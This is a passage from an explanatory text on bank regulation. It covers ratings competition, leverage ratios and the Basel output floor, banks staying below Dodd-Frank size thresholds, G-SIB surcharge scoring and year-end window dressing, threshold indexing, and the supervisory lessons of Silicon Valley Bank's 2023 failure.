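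Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings where their competitor Fitch had grown more, although legislators and regulators had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was large. One explanation is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, which gives it less reason to protect that reputation.

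Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute part of this. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of corporate ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. For CDOs, however, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies made upward adjustments beyond their models when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. CDOs were new and complicated, and relatively few firms arranged them, so an agency that lost one customer could lose many deals. Competition plausibly did more harm there than in ordinary bonds.

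Even an accurate rating can be a poor basis for capital requirements. Santos and co-authors (2018) point out that two loans with the same rating can differ in how likely they are to go bad in an economic downturn. The loan more exposed to a downturn pays more interest but requires no more capital. They found that banks with less capital chose syndicated loans of this kind, which are the most likely to fail when the bank's other loans are failing. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but most other countries still use them.

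### The case for simple measures

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012) that regulators had made the problem worse by answering complexity with more complexity. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that its angle of view stays roughly constant, and they thought regulators should also look for rules of thumb. They estimated that a large bank needed more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital ratio with internal models, compared with a handful under Basel I.

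Their argument is partly statistical. A bank's models have thousands of parameters, which the bank often has to estimate from a few years of data with very few defaults. Such models tend to fit chance patterns in that data that will not recur, so a cruder measure can predict better even though it ignores real differences in risk. Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 large banks using figures from the end of 2006. The leverage ratio, which ignores how risky a bank's assets are, helped to predict which banks would fail in the crisis, but the risk-weighted ratio did not help significantly.

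Other evidence also supports simpler capital rules. RBS met its risk-weighted minimum until it failed, and Ratnovski and Huang, in a study of 72 banks, identified equity below 4% of assets as a warning sign. Behn and colleagues interpreted their German results as support for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

But Haldane and Madouros studied one crisis, and most European regulators had not limited leverage before it. European banks were working to improve their risk-weighted ratios and had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because so few regulators used it. If it became the main requirement, banks would put the same effort into getting around it.

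If a 3% leverage ratio were the only capital requirement, banks could take more risk without holding more capital, and they would not need sophisticated models to do so. A bank would need €3 of capital for €100 of government bonds and the same for €100 of loans to property developers. Suppose the bonds earn €0.50 a year after funding costs, and the loans earn €3 after funding costs and average losses. The bonds then return about 17% on the capital behind them, and the loans return 100%. A bank at its limit can raise its profits by selling bonds and lending to developers, without changing its leverage ratio. Basel I had the same flaw for company loans, because it gave them all the same risk weight, and a leverage ratio alone extends that flaw to everything a bank owns.

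### A backstop and a floor

Regulators compromised by keeping risk weights but limiting how much banks can gain from low ones. Canada had combined risk weights with a leverage cap before the crisis. Basel III introduced a similar combination internationally by requiring tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures. Banks also need tier 1 capital of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, including a standard buffer. The leverage ratio is therefore the stricter requirement only for a bank whose average risk weight is below about 35% (3 divided by 8.5). For other banks, required capital still depends on the risk weights.

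In December 2017 the Committee added a limit on the models themselves, known as the output floor:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the model-based total and 72.5% of the standardised total

If a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of €50 billion and the standardised approach gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8%, its required capital rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so the bank can still use very low weights on one portfolio if its weights elsewhere are high enough.

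The floor stops extreme results but does little about moderate understatement of risk. If a bank lowered its PDs from 1% to 0.5% on a whole book of loans like the €10 million one above, its average weight would be 69.61%. The floor would raise that to 72.5%, restoring about €23,000 of the €182,000 in capital saved on each loan. In the German data, the average weight was 49.0% on the model-based loans and 61.6% on the others, a ratio of about 80%. If the two groups had similar standardised weights, a 72.5% floor would not have corrected the underestimates at all.

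American regulators plan to deal with this by no longer using banks' credit-risk models to set capital requirements. The largest American banks currently calculate risk-weighted capital both with and without their own models, and must comply with the stricter result. A March 2026 proposal would replace this with one calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes standardised weights for credit risk and a more restrictive approach to trading risk that still allows some use of models. The proposal has no output floor, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes, but a floor would have much less to limit without credit models. On 1 December 2026 Michelle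 Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to complete the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The same regulators have loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks. They argued that it discouraged banks from holding US government bonds, which are very safe but count in full towards the ratio. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman said in October that banks were using the extra room to hold more of these bonds. If so, the old requirement affected what banks bought, as critics of leverage ratios would expect. The change also lets the banks borrow more against the same capital.

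Britain and the European Union still let banks use their own credit models, and both have adopted the floor. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its final rules in January 2026, and the floor is due to start there at 60% on 1 January 2027. The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025 and rose to 55% in 2026. Both are due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

The EU has added a concession for companies without a credit rating, which are common in Europe. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may give such a company a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own model puts the PD at 0.5% or less. The limit on the model therefore depends partly on the model's own estimate. If the borrower of the €10 million loan had no rating, lowering its estimated PD from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the loan's contribution to the fully phased-in floor from €7.25 million of risk-weighted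 assets to about €4.7 million.

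## Banks that stay below size thresholds

Lawmakers often make banks' duties depend on total assets, partly because a bank can't lower that figure by estimating risk differently, as it can with risk-weighted assets. But a bank can choose how fast to grow. If expensive new duties begin at a particular size, managers have a reason to stop just short of it, or to wait until they can get well past it in one step.

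### The cost of reaching $10 billion

A bank that reaches $10 billion in assets takes on new duties for its whole business, so its costs jump although it has hardly grown. Income tax brackets avoid this problem by applying the higher rate only to income above the line, so a small pay rise never leaves anyone worse off.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) lists the rules that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 attached to its two main thresholds. At $10 billion, a bank had to run a stress test every year, accept a cap on the fees it charged merchants for debit card payments, report to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and create a risk committee with independent directors. At $50 billion, it also had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements, undergo further stress tests, and write an annual plan for winding itself up if it failed.

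Officials measured the $10 billion threshold differently for different rules. They averaged a bank's assets over the past four quarters for the stress tests and used its assets at the end of the calendar year for the debit card cap. The CFPB used the lowest asset figure from the last four quarters, so a bank came under its supervision only after a full year above $10 billion.

A hypothetical bank has $9.8 billion of assets and earns 1% a year on them. If it reached $10 billion, the added duties would cost it $8 million a year in staff, systems and lost card fees.

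| Assets | Profit before new duties | Cost of new duties | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.8 billion | $98 million | none | $98 million |
| $9.99 billion | $99.9 million | none | $99.9 million |
| $10.1 billion | $101 million | $8 million | $93 million |
| $10.8 billion | $108 million | $8 million | $100 million |
| $11.3 billion | $113 million | $8 million | $105 million |

Growing from $9.8 billion to $10.1 billion in assets would cost this bank $5 million a year. It would do better than a bank that stops just below the threshold only once it reached about $10.8 billion. That would take two years at 5% annual growth, and its shareholders would earn less in the meantime. If it instead bought a bank with $1.5 billion of assets, it would reach $11.3 billion at once. The bank would have to grow more if new business were less profitable than the old. If assets beyond $10 billion earned only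 0.5%, for example, it would have to reach $11.6 billion.

The cost of crossing a threshold also differs from bank to bank. The cap on debit card fees takes a lot of revenue from a bank with many ordinary current accounts and very little from one that lends mainly to businesses, so one bank may stay below the threshold while another of the same size chooses to grow past it.

### Bunching, slower growth and mergers

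In *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (2018), Federal Reserve economists Hou and Warusawitharana counted the banks up to 20% below and up to 20% above each threshold, before the crisis and after Dodd-Frank. The table gives quarterly averages.

| | 2003–2006 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with $8–10 billion | 10.5 | 22.6 |
| Banks with $10–12 billion | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Average ratio of below to above | 1.2 | 3.3 |
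| Banks with $40–50 billion | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Banks with $50–60 billion | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Average ratio of below to above | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The number of banks just under $10 billion doubled, while the number just over it hardly changed. A general change in bank sizes is unlikely to explain this, because at $25 billion, where no major duties began, the ratio of banks just under the line to banks just over it was 1.4 in both periods. The evidence at $50 billion is weaker because it rests on about five banks. Regulators were also examining large mergers more closely by then, which could have kept some banks from growing past $50 billion even if the duties did not deter them.

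Banks seem to stay below size thresholds by growing more slowly. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks close to a threshold expanded their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates on commercial loans. Their event study, which inferred investors' expectations from how share prices reacted to news, suggested that banks above the thresholds faced higher net regulatory costs.

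*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) covers banks on both sides of the $10 billion threshold. It compares how growth changed near the threshold after the new rules were announced with how it changed at banks further away. Banks approaching $10 billion took in deposits more slowly. When they were ready to cross, they grew faster by buying other banks, which were larger and riskier than the targets of comparable deals. *Bright Lines*, a policy brief by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, adds that these buyers also paid more than similar banks did before Dodd-Frank.

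Most banks that avoid the $10 billion threshold may only be delaying growth past it. Ballew and colleagues report that of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This is hard to reconcile with Hou and Warusawitharana's figure of 22.6 banks between $8 billion and $10 billion, unless most of those had only just grown to that size. The samples may also differ. Another weakness of the merger study is that it compares different banks with one another. Its estimated effects stayed about the same size after adjustment for permanent differences between banks, but were no longer statistically significant.

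There is also some evidence against avoidance. Hou and Warusawitharana cite Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who found that banks subject to the debit card fee cap did not strategically avoid the $10 billion asset threshold and instead recovered some of the lost revenue by raising fees on deposit accounts.

The most persuasive test came after Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in 2018 and regulators set new ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) compares bank sizes before and after this change, using data from 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion eased, and the rate at which banks grew past it roughly doubled. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Banks gathered below $100 billion only after duties began there, which a simple preference for round numbers would not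 explain.

Some banks still grew past the new thresholds. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to show much, especially since pandemic deposits and inflation were making almost every bank larger. Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted six regional banks just below $100 billion in early 2025 and described banks as crowded below the main thresholds.

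### Inferring the cost from the avoidance

Banks have a reason to exaggerate what a rule costs them, so Alvero and colleagues estimated the cost from bunching, the clustering of banks just below a size threshold. If a rule costs little, only banks that would otherwise be barely above the threshold will stay below it. If it costs more, banks that would otherwise be much larger will stay below it too.

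In their model, a bank has to pay more for funding as it grows, so its profit margin shrinks and at some point further growth stops being worthwhile. Call this point its natural size. A bank with a natural size of $10.2 billion gives up almost nothing by stopping at $10 billion, whereas one with a natural size of $15 billion gives up a lot and will cross. Somewhere between them is a bank for which the two choices are equally good. The cost of the duties, as a share of profit, is then:

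cost = 1 − (1 + *d*) × e^(−*d*)

Here *d* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that bank's natural size to the threshold. If its natural size is $11 billion, *d* is ln(1.1), or 0.095, and the cost is 0.43% of profit.

The three economists estimated their model from the sizes of American banks between 2010 and 2018. The ratio of banks with $10–11 billion in assets to banks with $9–10 billion fell from 1.09 before Dodd-Frank to 0.42 afterwards. From the distribution of bank sizes around the threshold, they estimated that the duties imposed at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profit, and that crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11%. Together, these come to $4.16 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets and average profits, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. By the same method, the cost for a bank with $10 billion is about $660,000 a year.

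Surveys of banks produced much higher figures. One by *Bank Director* magazine implied 9.9% of profit, and another by the American Action Forum implied 1.8%. Alvero and colleagues, however, found no clear rise in legal, audit or staff expenses at affected banks relative to unaffected ones. But that comparison leaves out costs that never appear as expenses, such as holding more capital, and it underestimates the burden if the banks that would bear the largest burden stay below the threshold.

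The 0.41% estimate assumes that each bank has a natural size, near which its profits are almost flat. In the model, a bank can therefore give up a tenth of its assets and lose less than half a per cent of its profits. In the invented example above, every dollar of assets earned the same 1%, so a bank that stopped at $10 billion instead of $11 billion would have lost 9% of its profits. Real banks are probably closer to the model, because they take their best opportunities first. But a bank that could have kept growing profitably for years loses more by stopping than it would in the model, so the true cost of the duties may be higher than the estimate.

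The estimates fell, as expected, after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. The cost at the $10 billion threshold dropped by about half and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared, although there was only a year of data after the change.

### Is a smaller bank a safer one?

Threshold avoidance may do some good if it keeps the largest banks smaller. Hou and Warusawitharana found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets shrank considerably relative to the economy between 2009 and 2017. They welcomed this, though they could not show that regulation caused it. The benefit is slight at the $10 billion threshold, because a bank with $10.5 billion in assets poses as little threat to the financial system as one with $9.9 billion.

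What a bank gives up to stay small matters more. Total assets, like the leverage ratio, are not adjusted for risk, so a bank trying to stay below a threshold will want to drop whatever earns least, often the bonds it could sell quickly in a run. Ballew and colleagues found that banks below the threshold mainly limited their investment portfolios and became less profitable. They found no relative fall in small-business lending and no rise in the loan rates they could measure. Bouwman and colleagues did find slower lending and higher rates, but their evidence on rates comes from syndicated loans, which mostly go to large companies. If Ballew and colleagues are right, borrowers hardly suffer, but the bank may hold fewer easily sold assets than it otherwise would.

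The mergers are more worrying because a threshold meant to contain risk gives banks a reason to buy larger and riskier targets in a hurry. The buyer then has to take on new regulatory duties while it integrates the new subsidiary, though the combined bank comes under the stricter rules.

The effects on the whole economy appear small. In simulations by Alvero and colleagues, the Dodd-Frank thresholds reduced bank lending by 0.065% and the output of bank-dependent firms by 0.02%. The market share of banks above $50 billion rose slightly, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered the market. That result is unwelcome for anyone who wanted to restrain big banks. The model leaves out non-bank lenders, which could take over some of the lending and carry risks of their own.

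A bank that stays at $9.9 billion for years does modest harm and, unlike a bank that shrinks for a single day, really is smaller than it would have been.

### How regulators score the largest banks

Size alone is too crude a measure for the world's largest banks, so regulators score them on systemic importance, meaning how much harm their failure would do to the financial system. Banks above a certain score must hold extra capital. The scoring method comes from the Basel Committee, and the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the American version, explains how it works.

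The score has five equally weighted categories: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. Some categories contain several indicators, and there are twelve in all. For each indicator:

points = (bank's amount ÷ world total) × weight × 10,000

Suppose a bank has 3% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, measured by the face value of the contracts. This indicator is one of three in the complexity category, which has a weight of 20%, so its own weight is a third of that, or 6.67%. It adds 3% × 6.67% × 10,000, or 20 basis points, to the bank's score, which is the sum of its points on all twelve indicators.

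A bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. It must add a surcharge to its capital requirement, and if it falls short it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| Above 529 | 3.5% or more |

The cutoff score of 130 is arbitrary. In *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, the Congressional Research Service (2017) pointed out that the scores produce no clear level at which banks become systemically important. The surcharge therefore has the same fault as the $10 billion threshold, but at several cutoffs.

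American G-SIBs also calculate a second score and are subject to whichever surcharge is higher. The second score replaces the category for services that are hard to replace with one for short-term wholesale funding, the kind of borrowing that failed at Northern Rock and RBS. It also multiplies most of the bank's figures by fixed numbers, whereas the first score divides them by world totals. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points in the score.

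A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 232 has a surcharge of 1.5%, or $15 billion. If its score drops to 228, the surcharge falls to 1%, or $10 billion, so a fall of less than 2% in measured importance reduces the capital it must hold by $5 billion. The bank could achieve that drop by cutting its derivatives by a fifth, which would remove 4 of the 20 points in the example above. Banks can do some of this by cancelling contracts that offset one another, which reduces the face value without changing their risk very much. A fall from 300 to 234 would matter far more to the financial system, but the surcharge would stay at 1.5%.

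### One day in December

The bank calculates its score from the figures it reports for 31 December, so it can be at 232 for the rest of the year and still score 228. Many of the activities in the score are easy to reverse. In a repo, for example, a bank lends cash overnight against securities. It can let these loans lapse on the last day of December and make them again in January.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), a European Central Bank paper by Markus Behn and three co-authors, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Activity can also dip in late December for innocent reasons, such as holidays or customers closing their own books, but these do not explain why banks with more to gain from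 a lower score made larger reductions.

In *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?*, a 2021 Bank for International Settlements study of European banks, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik concluded that year-end adjustments could be large enough to lower a bank's surcharge or keep it off the G-SIB list.

Window dressing has none of the possible benefits of staying small. The bank is as dangerous as before for the rest of the year but holds less capital. It also withdraws from markets on the same day as its rivals, so firms that rely on it for short-term cash may find cash scarce or expensive. A bank that doesn't window-dress may see its score rise, because the international score depends on each bank's share of a world total. If every bank cut its activities by the same proportion, no score would change.

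In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report most of the indicators as averages over the year. Two years later the Federal Reserve proposed averages for some indicators, expressly to discourage temporary year-end adjustments.

Averaging makes the trick much harder. Suppose the bank at 232 had to average four quarter-end scores. A dip to 228 in December would give it an average of 231, and it would keep the higher surcharge. For the average to round down to 229, it would need a December score under 222. With twelve monthly scores, it would need one under 202. Averaging daily figures would leave it little choice but to be smaller for much of the year.

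### Repairing a threshold

Averaging assets over several quarters prevents a bank from avoiding a threshold by shrinking briefly, but not from staying below it long term. Dodd-Frank's stress-test threshold used a four-quarter average, and banks still bunched below $10 billion in assets.

Smaller steps reduce the jump at each threshold. The Federal Reserve also proposed to reduce what it calls cliff effects in the surcharge. If the surcharge rose by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score, the fall from 232 to 228 would save the example bank $1 billion instead of $5 billion. Evidence from ordinary size thresholds mildly supports this approach. Siedlarek and Wang found less bunching at $250 billion, where existing duties mostly tighten, than at $100 billion, where new kinds of duty begin. But some duties, such as writing a plan for the bank's own failure, are hard to divide into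 steps.

Regulators can instead give a bank time to comply after it crosses a threshold. In the example at the start, a two-year delay would let the bank with $9.8 billion grow past the range in which crossing leaves it worse off, without buying another bank. But unlike smaller steps, a delay leaves the fastest-growing banks without stricter oversight while they are growing fastest.

Counting all of a group's assets together stops the simplest form of evasion. As Ballew and colleagues note, the $10 billion test applied to the holding company, so an owner could not avoid it by splitting a bank into two with $6 billion each. This only works if the total includes everything the group owns. Foreign banks had to put their American subsidiaries under a single holding company once they had $50 billion of American assets, but assets in branches did not count. A foreign bank near the limit could therefore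 stay below it by keeping more of its business in branches.

Regulators can also measure more than size. Since 2019 an American bank with at least $100 billion in assets has faced the duties of a $250 billion bank if it has $75 billion or more of short-term wholesale funding, off-balance-sheet exposure or assets outside its banks. These measures are closer to the risks regulators care about, but each one gives banks another threshold to stay below. A measure that is a ratio can also fall when a bank takes more risk. The second American G-SIB score currently divides wholesale funding by risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If it takes on riskier assets that raise the $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, it gets only 64. The Federal Reserve has proposed dropping the division.

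The last remedy is to let officials apply stricter standards to banks below the threshold. The 2018 law allows the Federal Reserve to do this for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, after considering factors such as their riskiness and complexity. A bank that stays below $250 billion therefore can't be sure of avoiding the stricter standards, but the regulator has to be willing to use this power and defend its decision. Dodd-Frank gave a council of regulators a similar power over financial firms that are not banks. In 2013 and 2014 the council designated four of them: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016. GE Capital sold most of its business and the council released it, which suggests that designation can make a firm less dangerous. By the end of 2018 the council had also released AIG and Prudential, and no firms remained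 designated.

### Indexing, and the American changes of 2025 and 2026

A threshold fixed in dollars gets stricter every year, because inflation and economic growth push more banks over it. A bank that crosses it because of inflation has not become more dangerous. US output in current dollars has roughly doubled since 2010, so a bank that had $10 billion in assets then and grew at the same rate would now have about $20 billion. Marsh and Jacobs, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that mergers drove most growth at individual banks before the pandemic but that inflation has mattered more since.

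Some thresholds already adjust for inflation. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, which concerns lending in poorer neighbourhoods, the upper limit for a "small bank" is $1.649 billion in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds* (2026). The international G-SIB score adjusts differently, by dividing a bank's figures by world totals. The second American score doesn't divide by world totals, so it rises with the economy even if a bank's share of the market stays the same.

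In November 2025 the FDIC adopted a rule that raised several of its thresholds and tied them to inflation. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal would index the second G-SIB score to economic growth. It would also make a one-time cut to the fixed multipliers, dividing them by 1.2, as Orrick notes. Indicators that now add 240 points would then add 200.

How much the thresholds rise depends heavily on the index used. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve suggested linking the main size thresholds to nominal GDP, which includes both inflation and real growth. Risk.net's *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that catching up with growth since the last update would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $250 billion one to about $355 billion. Five banks would leave the $250 billion tier, and two more would leave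 the large-bank regime. Adjusting for consumer prices alone would have raised the thresholds by only about a quarter. One argument for using GDP is that the damage from a bank's failure depends on its size relative to the economy. But adjusting for prices is enough to offset inflation, and any further increase is a decision to supervise some banks less.

Bank lobby groups want both the catch-up and automatic indexing, and they have asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider the number of tiers (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In September 2026 Senator Katie Britt prepared a bill to index the thresholds (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). By October the Federal Reserve was planning to raise the size thresholds for its tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On 1 December it was preparing to complete the new G-SIB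 rule and considering adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes.

If thresholds are adjusted only every five years and the economy grows by 5% a year in current dollars, a $100 billion threshold would jump to about $128 billion at the first adjustment. A bank with $99 billion in assets in the fourth year would have even more reason to stop growing until the threshold rose.

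## Silicon Valley Bank and the raised thresholds

In 2018 Congress raised the main American size threshold for stricter bank standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed less than five years later, when its parent company had about $212 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

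Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave his staff about six weeks to review the bank's failure, and in the report he published in April 2023 he partly blamed the raised thresholds. Michelle Bowman, who now holds the post, commissioned another review and announced in September 2026 that it had found the thresholds were not to blame. The two reviews mostly concern different effects of the change, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

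### The 2018 law and the 2019 tiers

Regional banks and their trade associations lobbied for years against the $50 billion threshold. In a 2015 statement to the Senate Banking Committee, SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise it, arguing that banks like his posed no risk to the financial system. SVB then had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the threshold. The lobbying alone doesn't prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since some officials also thought the threshold was too low. In 2014, Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of regulation, had suggested raising it to $100 billion.

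Congress raised the threshold well above that figure, with votes from both parties, but the Federal Reserve kept its discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories by size and a few measures of risk, and gave most banks in that range the lightest set of requirements. The table uses the Federal Reserve's comparison of the requirements SVB's parent company faced with those it would have faced under the older rules.

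| Duty | Rules in force | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every two years, first due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Quarterly, from July 2022 | Monthly |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | None | Full ratio |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Bank could ignore them in its capital | Deducted from capital from 2021 |
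| Plan for winding up the parent company | None | From July 2019 |

The liquidity coverage ratio is the one-month Basel III requirement that RBS would have fallen far short of in 2008. Under the older rules, the full ratio and the deduction for bond losses applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. SVB would have been covered only because of its foreign exposure, which passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. It might have kept that exposure lower to avoid the requirements, as other banks stay below size thresholds.

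### Deposits, bonds and a two-day run

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. When those funds raised large sums in 2020 and 2021, the companies they backed deposited the money at SVB. GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that SVB's assets grew 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks.

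Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, and a company's payroll account could easily hold more. At the end of 2022, about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Supervisors of regional banks commonly measured stability by the share of funding that came from core deposits, which excluded brokered and large fixed-term deposits but included large current accounts. SVB looked safe on that measure. Ratnovski and Huang had found that deposit funding best predicted which banks would survive 2008, but SVB's deposits came from companies that knew one another, shared investors and had strong reason to withdraw their money at the same time.

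SVB put much of the money into government-backed mortgage bonds. Borrowers were very unlikely to default, but the bonds paid a fixed rate for many years. SVB planned to hold about $90 billion of bonds until they matured. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would lower their value by roughly 6.2%, or $5.6 billion. Rates rose much further than that in 2022. By the end of the year, SVB's unrealised loss on these bonds was about $15 billion, more than its $13.7 billion of core capital. Accounting rules let the bank carry the bonds at cost as long as it did not sell them.

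The bank's managers had warnings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the Barr review, SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by assuming in its model that deposits would stay longer, which changed the result but not the risk. It also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose, because they were reducing its short-term profits. Executives' bonuses depended on earnings and returns to shareholders, with no measure of risk.

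On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. California's bank regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March, and two days later the federal government guaranteed all its deposits.

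### Outgrowing the rules

Banks came under closer supervision when their average assets over four quarters reached $100 billion. Averaging stops a bank from crossing the threshold because of one unusual quarter, but it also delays the response to real growth. For a bank growing steadily, the delay is a little over four months at any growth rate. A bank growing at 5% a year would have about $102 billion when its average reached $100 billion, while a bank that triples in two years, as SVB did, would have about $121 billion.

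The phase-in periods caused a much longer delay. A bank that crossed the threshold by 30 September became subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests on 1 January of the second year after that. SVB crossed in 2021, so it became subject to them in January 2023. But the Federal Reserve tested banks in this tier only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test would have come in 2024, and the capital requirement based on it would have started that October.

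SVB had doubled in size again and bought its long-term bonds by July 2022, when the internal liquidity tests became compulsory. It failed the tests immediately and repeatedly. In 2020 it could have responded to such failures by buying shorter-term bonds, but by 2022 selling the long-term ones would have turned paper losses into real ones. A phase-in gives an ordinary bank time to hire staff and build systems, but during this one SVB took on most of the risk that the new requirements were meant to limit.

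A different team of supervisors also took over at $100 billion. The San Francisco Fed had about eight people supervising SVB and planned to have 20 on the new team, but it started building that team only after the bank had crossed that threshold, and still had only 15 at the end of 2022. Staff described a "cliff effect", according to the Federal Reserve. They had not prepared SVB earlier partly because policymakers in Washington worried that supervisors would impose large-bank standards on banks below the threshold. The hours supervisors spent on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019.

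### Findings without orders

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices that a bank must correct a problem. Comparable banks had about a third as many. Twenty of the findings concerned governance and controls, including many about computer security, and six concerned liquidity. Federal Reserve records show that supervisors were slow to move from findings to stronger action.

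| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated SVB's liquidity "strong", the top grade |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how it managed liquidity |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on its interest rate models |
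| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Still drafting an informal enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

The new team considered downgrading SVB in late 2021, but officials decided they needed more evidence because the old team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The rating SVB received in the lower tier therefore helped it avoid an immediate downgrade after it moved to the higher tier.

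SVB also broke a binding regulation when it failed its own liquidity tests, and the Federal Reserve's reviewers thought this should have led to an urgent finding. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". In the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they also noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk, but communicated them only as advice. Officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year, and in 2022 praised the team responsible for SVB.

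Barr's reviewers attributed part of the delay to a change in policy after 2018. Staff told them about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising a bank. No written policy required this, but the pressure affected decisions. In 2021, for example, supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it.

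These interviews are useful evidence of what supervisors believed, but supervisors explaining their own inaction have a reason to blame their superiors. The inspector general also found that officials "should have acted earlier or taken stronger action", as Banking Dive reports, and that the regional-bank team's approach had not kept up with SVB's risks. But the law firm Davis Polk (2023) pointed out that the inspector general, unlike Barr in his review, did not name a less assertive culture as a root cause. Banks' lawyers have an interest in that distinction because it helps them defend the higher burden of proof.

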